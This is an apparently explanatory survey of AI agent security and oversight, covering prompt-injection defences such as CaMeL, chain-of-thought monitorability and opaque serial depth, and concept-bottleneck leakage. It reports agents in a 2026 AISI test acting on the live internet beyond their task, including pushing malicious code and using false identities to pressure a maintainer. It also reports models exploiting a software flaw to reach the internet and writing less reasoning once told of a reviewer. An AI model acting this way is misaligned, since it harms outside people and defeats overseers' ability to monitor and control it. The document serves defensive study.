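CaMeL fails some tasks because its planner has to write code that handles a tool's result before that result exists, whereas an ordinary agent sees the result before deciding what to do with it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo don't explain what form a tool's output takes. It had to add this information for every tool before CaMeL was reasonably useful, as the original CaMeL evaluation had also done. The paper treats this as a modest, one-off documentation task. It is probably easier for a company with twenty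 stable tools than for an agent that encounters new websites every day.

Other tasks conflict with the split between planner and reader, which exists to keep untrusted text from controlling the tools. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the untrusted text is supposed to determine the actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL ran this task with its policies switched off, the planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program to carry out each of the file's instructions with the matching tool. The program did what the user had asked, but it also gave whoever wrote the file control over the tools, and two attacks succeeded this way.

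With the policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in these reruns, but its usefulness collapsed. The policies are therefore essential, because separating the two models isn't enough on its own. The original CaMeL evaluation also recorded two successful injections, which *The LLMbda Calculus* explains. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had influenced. In the other, which was arguably not an attack, the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a success by the attacker. Four independent defences of this type had trouble with much the same cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* takes this as a limit of tracking the flow of information. If a user delegates a decision to a document, software can't tell from the data's origin whether the document deserves that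 trust.

The same paper reports that a system called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security on this benchmark while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent. So the loss of usefulness may be due more to how CaMeL is built than to enforcement in general.

CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a more fine-grained way to authorise tool calls, compared it with several simpler defences and found it significantly slower than those that only filter text or add to the prompt.

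### Who writes the rules

Every design of this kind needs policies. In CaMeL, people write them in advance for each tool. This takes a lot of work, and a rule written for all users can't anticipate what one user will want at a given moment. In several other systems, a language model writes rules for the task at hand.

*CapLite* describes three of these defenses and compares them with CaMeL in a single AgentDojo setup. Progent generates a policy from the user's request, checks every call against it, and updates it after each successful call. Some read-only tools are always available. IPIGuard first draws a graph of the tool calls the task needs and their dependencies, then follows it. DRIFT assigns privileges to tools and builds constraints for the task, and has separate components that isolate injected text and validate the agent's actions.

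These systems fit the rules to the task, but they weaken the tamper-proofing that Anderson asked for. If the model that updates a policy also reads the results of tool calls, an attacker who controls a result may be able to influence the next rule. The policy may also be wrong, which is a particular worry with small models. *CapLite* proposes a defence for small models that doesn't rely on anything security-related that a model has written.

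Rules must also cover messages between agents. If a research agent reads a poisoned web page and then writes to a purchasing agent, the purchasing agent may treat the message as a request from a trusted source. Running CaMeL inside each agent doesn't by itself restrict what the agents send each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* therefore extends the checks to these messages and tests the result on a version of AgentDojo with several agents.

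### When the check is complete but wide

Suppose the email assistant also gets a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model types. Each command is a tool call and still passes through the gateway. But a 200-character command made from the 95 characters on a keyboard can carry about 1,300 bits, so there are far more possible commands than anybody could review in advance.

Commands can also start other programs. An agent can save a script with one call and run it with another. The second call may contain only the script's name, but the script may then open a thousand network connections, none of which is a tool call. A gateway could read the script first, which would often help, but no procedure can determine what every possible program will do when it runs, a limit that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

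Engineers can restore coverage by putting the check lower down, in the operating system or the network, where each file access and each connection has to pass it separately. The reviewer then sees every effect but knows much less about its purpose. A request to "send Tom the new office address" is easy to judge, but a connection that sends four kilobytes to a foreign server could be part of a software update or a message to a stranger. A developer who wants to check every action and also understand its purpose may need checks at both levels.

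Open internet access is similarly wide. A website that hosts software lets visitors download programs, but also create accounts, write to people and propose changes to other people's code. A rule that permits connections to the site permits all of this unless the network software can distinguish these uses. Even a rule that permits only reading lets the agent choose which addresses to request, and whoever runs the site can see those choices.

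Permitted actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that manages a company's backups might be allowed to change how many days the system keeps them and to run the job that deletes expired ones. Both actions are routine, but if the agent sets the period to zero and then runs the job, it deletes all the backups.

CaMeL's tags catch one important class of harmful sequence. If an agent reads a confidential file and later tries to email part of it to an outsider, the tag stays with the text and the email tool's policy can block the message. The tags don't help with the backups, because no confidential data is sent anywhere. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. A rule might forbid any deletion after a change to the retention period unless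 a person has confirmed the change. Temporal logic can also require that something eventually happen, for instance that the agent either pays for each booking or cancels it. A check that can only block individual calls can't guarantee that. However, somebody still has to think of each dangerous sequence and write a rule for it, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of tools.

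### The AISI incident of July 2026

In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, wide access mattered more than any gap in the enforcement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, usually by finding a protected piece of data. AISI was comparing an old version of this environment with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total.

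AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. They needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. For the same reason, the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions outside the test, on the live internet, against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of them, or about one in five.

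In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had set up the runs as independent tests, but agents in separate runs also affected one another through the internet. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

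AISI found no evidence of lasting harm to anyone. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran.

No agent broke out of its virtual machine, and according to AISI none tried to. The boundary around AISI's internal systems therefore held, but the incident is poor evidence of its strength, because the agents did everything through a permitted connection and didn't need to defeat any software.

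AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also went beyond the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid using the internet in this way, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also admitted that it had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

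### Changes to access after the incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. First, it would build fine-grained network controls into the simulated networks, as it already did in all its other evaluations, and require anyone who wanted internet access for a test to justify it. Second, it would monitor evaluations in real time and be able to block actions as they happened. Third, it would design each evaluation on the assumption that a capable agent might exceed its instructions, and set limits beforehand on how far the agent could go. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and on 1 October 2026 the institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

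AISI (2026) later published a separate study of the model's reasoning during the incident, but it did not make the safety of the tests depend on the results. It wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". The case for enforced coverage is that an operator who relies on it can misjudge the model's intentions and still be safe, as long as they are right about the connections.

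Operators are sometimes wrong about the connections. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner had built for it. The instructions to Claude described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic later searched its records for similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing else as severe.

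A mistake like this is easy to test for. Before a run starts, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from the test machine and check that the connection fails. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance issued in November, warns organisations against relying only on prompts or on a model's own safeguards. It recommends that they work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, limit its permissions, and give it short-lived passwords and keys that staff can revoke. It also recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

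OpenAI went further in October, announcing that its frontier models would no longer have any internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). Without a connection, developers don't need a policy or a reviewer to check internet requests. The model also can't learn from using the live internet, so this approach suits training and testing better than it suits a product meant to book flights.

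### What more capable agents do to enforced coverage

Some of these designs become more practical as models become more capable. CaMeL depends on a planner that can write a correct program without seeing the data, and newer models are better at this. In the *AutoDojo* tests, GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3% of its tasks under CaMeL, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 52.6%. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini under CaMeL succeeded 1.8% of the time. Part of the drop in task completion under enforcement is therefore due to weak models, and should shrink as models improve.

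But a planner that programs better is also better at getting around obstacles. The planner that wrote a loop to carry out a file's instructions had no hostile purpose, but in trying to complete the task it rebuilt the route that CaMeL had removed. The policy check still applied to that program's tool calls. If CaMeL had relied on the planner never writing such a program, its protection would have weakened with each new model.

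Flaws in the enforcing software also matter more as agents become more capable. In another incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which Axios contrasts with the configuration mistake in Anthropic's tests. Once agents can find a flaw, it gives them a way past the restrictions, even if the engineers have changed nothing since the flaw was out of reach. An older model's failure to break out of a test is therefore weak evidence that a newer one would fail too.

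This makes Anderson's old demand for a small mechanism more important. A virtual machine, an operating system and a network filter together contain millions of lines of code, any of which might have a flaw that lets an agent through. An interpreter for a restricted language, with a few dozen policies, is much easier to examine completely. It still runs on top of the larger system, but an agent that can submit only short programs in that language has far fewer ways to reach the flaws underneath than one with a shell. Defenders can also use capable models to look for flaws before an agent finds them, but they may not find and repair them fast enough, since an agent needs only one serious flaw that they missed.

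An operator may also fail to notice when the enforcement fails. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. The delays in these cases support her argument. AISI's alarm came after three days, and at least two organisations learned from Anthropic that someone had been in their systems.

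The pressure to give an agent more permissions may be hardest to resist when it comes from users. An agent that can only draft replies is of limited use to someone who knows it could also arrange the meeting, book the train and pay for it. Each of these tasks needs another permission, and each permission gives the reviewer more kinds of action to understand and many more combinations of them. AISI had good reasons for opening its tests to the internet, as does a company that gives its programming agent a shell, since most programming is impossible without one. Every action of such an agent can still pass through a check that nobody has found a way around, but the check will have become so permissive that it stops very little.

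## Chain of thought: how much reasoning must be written down

When an agent has a shell and internet access, its chain of thought may be the only place where a reviewer can find out what a permitted command is for. But engineers can't force all of a model's reasoning through a monitor the way they can with tool calls. They can remove a network connection, but they have no software that can hold back a model's internal computation until the model has written it down. A model has to write out its reasoning only when it can't do the job without writing, so how far a reviewer can rely on the chain of thought depends on how much the model can work out silently.

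### Why long reasoning passes through tokens

A hash function scrambles text into a code that looks random. Suppose a user asks a model with 22 layers to hash a word, then hash the result, and so on for 512 rounds. Nobody knows a shortcut for a good hash function, so the model has to finish each round before starting the next. Even if each round took only two layers, a generous assumption, the model would have completed only 11 rounds by its last layer.

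A longer prompt doesn't help. Attention lets the model use what it computed at earlier tokens, but layer 12 can use only what layers 1 to 11 produced there. Lower layers can't use a result that first appears in layer 22 unless the model writes it down. The written text then enters at layer 1 on the next pass, and the model can do another 11 rounds. To reach 512 rounds, it has to write down an intermediate result at least 46 times.

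Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory, where it stores results it needs for further reasoning. From this they derive the externalized reasoning property, which holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but readability depends on habits the model picked up in pretraining, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings.

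Models also write down much more than they need to. Agents that fell for a prompt injection have written things like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which is very helpful to a reviewer, but an agent could make the same transfer without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity, and they admit that nobody knows how many of the successes of chain-of-thought monitoring so far are due to each.

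The difference matters because a model can lose its propensity to write down reasoning while its abilities stay the same. This might happen because training penalizes long reasoning, or because the model learns that somebody is reading. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told about a reviewer, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can't drop the written steps of the hashing task in the same way, because it would then get the answer wrong.

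### Opaque serial depth

To use necessity in a safety argument, a developer needs to measure how much sequential work a model can do between one readable point and the next. Counting layers is an imprecise measure, partly because engineers disagree about what a layer is. Some would count the small rescaling steps between the main operations as layers. An attention layer also does more sequential work than a plain multiplication by weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore took a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

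They break the computation down into a circuit, a diagram of simple operations called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. A gate may add two numbers, multiply them, or take the larger or smaller. It may also apply a smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor for every gate, this is also the number of time steps the computation would take.

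Many different circuits compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network *f* by the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of ( max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*) )

Only circuits of reasonable size qualify (formally, the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of the network's weights). Without that limit, one could replace any network with a huge lookup table that lists the right output for every possible input. The table would be shallow, but that wouldn't show that the original network did no sequential reasoning.

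When a model runs many times in a row, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the passes into one large circuit and mark the nodes that people can read, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. They trace every path backwards from each readable node until it reaches another, and measure the depth of the circuit in between. The largest such depth is the model's opaque serial depth. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning may do a great deal of sequential work in total, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single pass.

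The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit has only one input, so it does one multiplication and one replacement. The depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit has four inputs. The four multiplications happen side by side and count as 1. A gate can add only two numbers, so adding four takes two rounds: two pairs first, then the two sums. The replacement adds 1, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
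- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, a depth of 3.

The longest path therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 gates. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so every depth formula contains logarithms. A layer with a thousand inputs per unit needs 10 rounds of addition, so a much wider network is only slightly deeper.

The same method works for real models. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with about a billion weights, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in the token and choosing the next one add 48, for a total of 4,490. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many weights but is only 2.6 times as deep, with 62 layers and a depth of 11,662 at its own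 maximum length.

### Latent reasoning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows for several architectures. For an ordinary transformer it is

O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*))

where *L* is the number of layers, *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and *D* is how many numbers the model keeps for each token. The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. A longer text hardly matters here, because *T* appears only inside a logarithm.

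A recurrent network passes internal numbers directly from each token to the next. A path through it can go up through the layers or sideways along the text, so its depth is

O((*L* + *T*) log *D*)

and *T* is no longer inside a logarithm. Doubling a long text roughly doubles the amount of sequential work that the model can do without writing anything readable.

In Coconut, a latent reasoning method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer straight back into its first as its next "thought", without choosing a token. Each such step has the depth of a full pass through the model. If the model takes *T*cot of these steps and nobody can read them, the depth grows to O(*L* × *T*cot × (log *T* + log *D*)).

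The table works out these formulas for a model with 50 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. In the last row, every token is a latent thought. Because the calculations leave out the constants, the absolute values mean little, but the ratios show how differently the designs behave.

| Architecture | Depth at about 1,000 tokens | Depth at about 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | 1,100 | 1,600 |
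| Recurrent network | 12,900 | 12.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought | 1.1 million | 1.7 billion |

A memory that stores internal numbers between conversations is even worse. If the model can read from it, think further and write the result back, no formula in *L*, *T* and *D* can limit how much reasoning the model did without writing it as text to produce a stored item.

A looped transformer lies between these cases. If it runs all its layers *k* times for each token, its depth is multiplied by *k*. Nobody would call two runs latent reasoning, but once a developer has built the loop, raising *k* to 10 or 50 is much easier than building a model with thousands of layers.

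### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which nodes somebody has marked as readable. In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a stricter and more specific rule. To count as readable, a set of nodes must have learned in pretraining to produce material that people understand, including prose, code and images. The nodes may output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, and developers must not have altered the model to treat the tokens as an encoding of another type of data.

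One consequence is that training corrections must not flow back through the tokens. An algorithm computes these corrections, one small change for each weight, by working backwards from the model's errors. If they flowed back through the tokens, training could shift each token's numbers towards whatever helps the next layer, and nothing would keep those numbers close to what a human writer meant by the word.

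The rule excludes Coconut's lists of numbers. It also excludes abstract chain of thought, which gives a model extra tokens unconnected to human language, even though each of these tokens carries as few bits as an ordinary word. It excludes mixtures of tokens too, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count them as readable, because they are made of ordinary words and only a few of the possible combinations seem to matter in practice.

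Sheffield and colleagues call their measure NLS depth, for the "natural-language-rooted" nodes that separate the stretches of hidden computation. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can often replace several of the older kind. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954. The same model came out at 4,490 with the older gates, so comparing two models is meaningless unless both figures use the same kind of gate.

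No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. In these models, depth has grown roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights in use. Developers usually increase the number of weights in proportion to the square root of training computation. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so depth should grow by a factor of about 5^(1/8), or 1.22, each year and double every three to four years.

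### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1 times

The figures for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model released by Google DeepMind, differ widely depending on which nodes count as readable. The model starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing one token after another. Between rounds it passes on the current draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate words, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

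*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's depth both ways. If nobody can read what passes between rounds, the depth is up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on. If people can read it, each round starts afresh from readable material and the depth drops to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma. The larger figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

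Engels and colleagues restricted the blends to find out which figure was right. In one version they kept only the eight most likely words at each position, and in another they kept only words the model gave a probability above 3%. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it was not relying on subtler information in the blends.

They then examined the surviving words in answers to 800 real user requests. With the 3% cut-off, most were the word that finally appeared at or near that position, or one similar in meaning. The eight-word version was harder to interpret because the model often gave its first choice nearly all the probability, which left the other seven more or less arbitrary.

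This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's drafts are readable, but weaker evidence that a reviewer can follow the reasoning, because any word can change in any round and later words can influence earlier ones. A reader who sees "The answer is 8" in one draft and "The answer is 7" in the next knows that the guess changed but not why. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on this model's design, which pulls the blends towards the numbers that stand for real words. Heavy reinforcement learning could undo that pull.

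Sheffield and colleagues still give DiffusionGemma a high NLS depth, and they expect decoding such internal states to become less effective as models grow. The two positions are compatible because Engels and colleagues tested a finished model, whereas NLS depth is meant for a developer deciding whether to build one, before there is anything to test. But a developer who relied only on NLS depth might reject a design that would have been about as readable as an ordinary transformer.

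### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which press reports said used recurrent depth, another name for looping. It also seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. The reports suggested that Astra looped only a little, and Greenblatt accepted that it still relied on written reasoning, but he feared that OpenAI or its competitors would now increase the number of loops until models reasoned almost entirely in their internal numbers.

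OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to stop confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker but attributed this to causes other than architecture. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results.

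Pachocki's statement rules out the most alarming interpretation, that Astra has a latent chain of thought, because such a model would be hundreds or thousands of times as deep as GPT-4. But Astra could still be deeper than its immediate predecessors, which are a more useful comparison than GPT-4, a model from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues note that open models had hardly become deeper since GPT-4, with one very recent exception. They think OpenAI's models before Astra were plausibly about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced. At the usual rate of growth, depth takes about three and a half years to double.

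Nobody disputes that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's own model card, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the trend worried him deeply and that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute.

In November, OpenAI published a fuller study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that models reason better without a chain of thought when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes had the same effect. The study is compatible with both sides of the September argument, but the pretraining finding is more troubling for anyone who relies on models needing to write down their reasoning. Developers can choose not to loop a model, but they are unlikely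 to give up better pretraining, and OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales them up.

### How much models can do without writing

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, and experiments can measure how much it does. AISI, the British institute, has been measuring this in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

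In one of these tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty by how long it would take a strong competition mathematics student to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reported. The best model AISI had tested earlier reached about six minutes. Astra itself answered far faster than the estimated student times.

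A second group got a similar result with a broader set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, estimates that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, on which a model succeeds half the time. Using data up to April 2026, the group had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

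The exact figures are uncertain. Astra solved so many of the second group's tasks that few were left to show where its limit lies. When AISI made a preliminary estimate of 30 minutes in September, it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, the jump is so large that most of it would remain even if the figures were quite far off.

The time a person needs to solve a problem doesn't convert directly into depth. Over 40 minutes, a student recalls theorems, tries one approach, gives up and tries another. A model may recall everything at once and try several approaches in parallel, so it can solve a problem that takes a person a long time without doing many steps in sequence. That would explain how measured ability rose nearly sevenfold when depth probably rose threefold at most. But Astra also did much better on tasks designed to require sequential steps, such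 as hashing and look-ups where each entry points to the next, so on those tasks it either does more steps in sequence than its predecessors or has found ways to need fewer.

### What a depth bound leaves open

Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is likely to be intractable, so every published depth is an upper limit. An upper limit suits a safety argument because the model can't do more sequential work than it allows, but a high figure may be a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, looks unusually deep because each of its 61 layers twice runs a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Those repetitions account for 12,200 steps of its depth, but the routine has no learned weights and could hardly be used for reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their own definition.

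A low figure is also hard to interpret. Nobody knows how many elementary operations it takes to plan an act of sabotage, so nobody can say whether 11,662 is safely below that number. OpenAI's results on pretraining also imply that two models of the same depth can differ greatly in what they do with it. If a better-trained model does more useful reasoning in each layer, it may have to write down less of its reasoning even though the bound stays the same.

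Depth also doesn't limit parallel work, which can sometimes replace sequential work. Suppose each of 10,000 lockers contains the number of another locker, and a model has to start at locker 17 and follow the trail for 512 moves. Following it one locker at a time takes 512 steps. But in a single round, the model could look up where two moves lead from every locker. A second round gives it four moves, a third gives it eight, and the ninth gives it all 512. This takes 90,000 look-ups instead of 512, but only nine rounds have to happen in sequence. A transformer does a lot of parallel work in each pass, so some tasks that seem to require long written reasoning may not need it.

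Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer that, if a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is true, there are problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast in sequence but that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random, which sounds a lot like what a scheming agent would have to do. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases of the problem, and a particular plan to cause harm might be an easy one. Sheffield and colleagues argue more practically that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but at some point it probably has to settle on one, find out what is wrong with it and improve it, and those steps come one after another.

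Some harmful acts need almost no reasoning. A single binary choice sent $894 million of Citibank's money to the wrong recipients, and an agent that can delete backups doesn't need a long plan to do it. Korbak and colleagues accept this and expect it to matter more as people trust AI systems with higher stakes. They reply that the worst outcomes do need planning, especially when the system has to avoid detection. Sheffield and colleagues give examples such as starting a hidden copy of a model inside the company that built it, or performing well in training to gain power later. A check on tool calls is a more natural defence against the simple acts, because a reviewer can refuse to let an agent erase every backup without knowing why it wants to.

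That reply works less well for small harmful additions to honest work. Suppose a company asks an agent to write a large accounting program. The agent has to write out pages of reasoning to do it, but deciding to leave one deliberate weakness in the login code may take a single unwritten step. The agent only has to write down the reasoning that the harm adds to the task, and only as much of it as the model can't do internally.

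The available experiments suggest that models can't yet hide much more than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 2025 stress test in which models needed their chain of thought to succeed and found it difficult to get past a reviewer. In a similar OpenAI test, Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while working on something else. It could solve them, but a reviewer that read both its reasoning and its actions, and knew to look for stray mathematics, noticed every time. Detection is harder for a reviewer that doesn't know what to look for.

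### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and publish the NLS depth of their models. Unlike depth measurements, direct tests of silent reasoning require a finished model, and their results depend on how hard the testers push the model and whether it is really trying.

Developers guard their architectures closely, so the proposal calls for little detail. A company would report its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public design, calculating both the same way. If a harmless routine like DeepSeek's inflated the figure, the company could exclude the routine and explain how little computation and how few learned weights it involved. Companies would also say whether they had trained a model on the output of a much deeper one, because this might teach a shallow model skills it could never have developed itself, such as hiding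 messages in its text.

Pachocki's statement about Astra was roughly a disclosure of this kind, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders know that the ratio is below two without knowing the GPT-4 figure it is measured against. Europe may have a more formal route. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office.

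Disclosure would work best against the danger Greenblatt described. A company that moved to latent reasoning would have to report a depth hundreds of times that of its last model, and competitors and regulators would see it at once. Disclosure would do little about the slower change OpenAI found, in which better pretraining lets a model of the same depth do more without writing out its reasoning. Only direct tests can detect that change, and their designers will need harder problems because Astra has already solved most of the current ones.

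## Concept bottlenecks: information the labels do not show

The part of a concept bottleneck model that makes the final prediction receives only the concepts, so the model can't bypass them the way a language model can leave out its written reasoning when it doesn't need it. Because coverage is built into the network, these models are a good place to test the premise that nothing consequential crosses in a form the reviewer can't see. Researchers have been testing that premise since 2021, on networks small enough to retrain many times, and have found that it fails more easily than one might expect.

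### How the model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their examples is a model that a radiologist uses to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. An ordinary network would predict the grade directly from the X-ray, but theirs has two parts. The first, *g*, reads the X-ray *x* and gives a value to each of several concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second, *f*, predicts the grade from those values, so the whole prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). A developer can convert almost any network to this design by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match what radiologists recorded.

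If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur value and *f* will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. A probe on an ordinary network doesn't allow it, because nothing downstream depends on the probe's output.

They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, *g* learns to predict concepts from images, and *f* learns to predict the grade from the true concept values. The two parts meet only after training.
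- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, errors included.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing a single loss.

For each training example, the joint loss is

L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ L_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

L_Y penalizes a wrong grade, L_C penalizes a wrong value for concept *j*, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has meaningless labels.

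Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 3) | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

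These results were encouraging in 2020 because older concept models had performed much worse than ordinary networks. The bottleneck did not hurt performance on knees and, with joint training, lowered accuracy on birds by 2.4 percentage points. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, although the corrections came from the dataset's labels rather than from a working radiologist. The concepts also made the bird models more robust to changes in background. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model.

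In one exception, a knee model trained jointly with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when it was given the true concept values. Its second part had apparently learned to use information in the predicted values other than the concepts.

### What a decimal can hide

A bird either has black wings or doesn't, but *g* produces a number such as 0.9731, and sequential and joint models pass on that number or an equivalent unrounded score. A reviewer reads 0.9731 as "yes, 97% sure". A yes or no carries at most one bit, while a four-digit decimal can take 10,000 values and carry up to 13.3 bits.

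Suppose *g* has recognized a bird as species 131. It could output 0.9801 for black wings and 0.9731 for a hooked beak. The reviewer sees two confident, correct scores. The second part of the network takes the last two digits of each score, 01 and 31, and uses them to look up species 131. The prediction doesn't depend on the other 110 concepts, or on what the bird's wings and beak look like.

Instead of using decimal digits, real networks can learn other codes that work in much the same way. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so having fur and a tail doesn't distinguish them. But if *g* gives fur a slightly higher probability than a tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs, *f* can distinguish them by comparing the two numbers.

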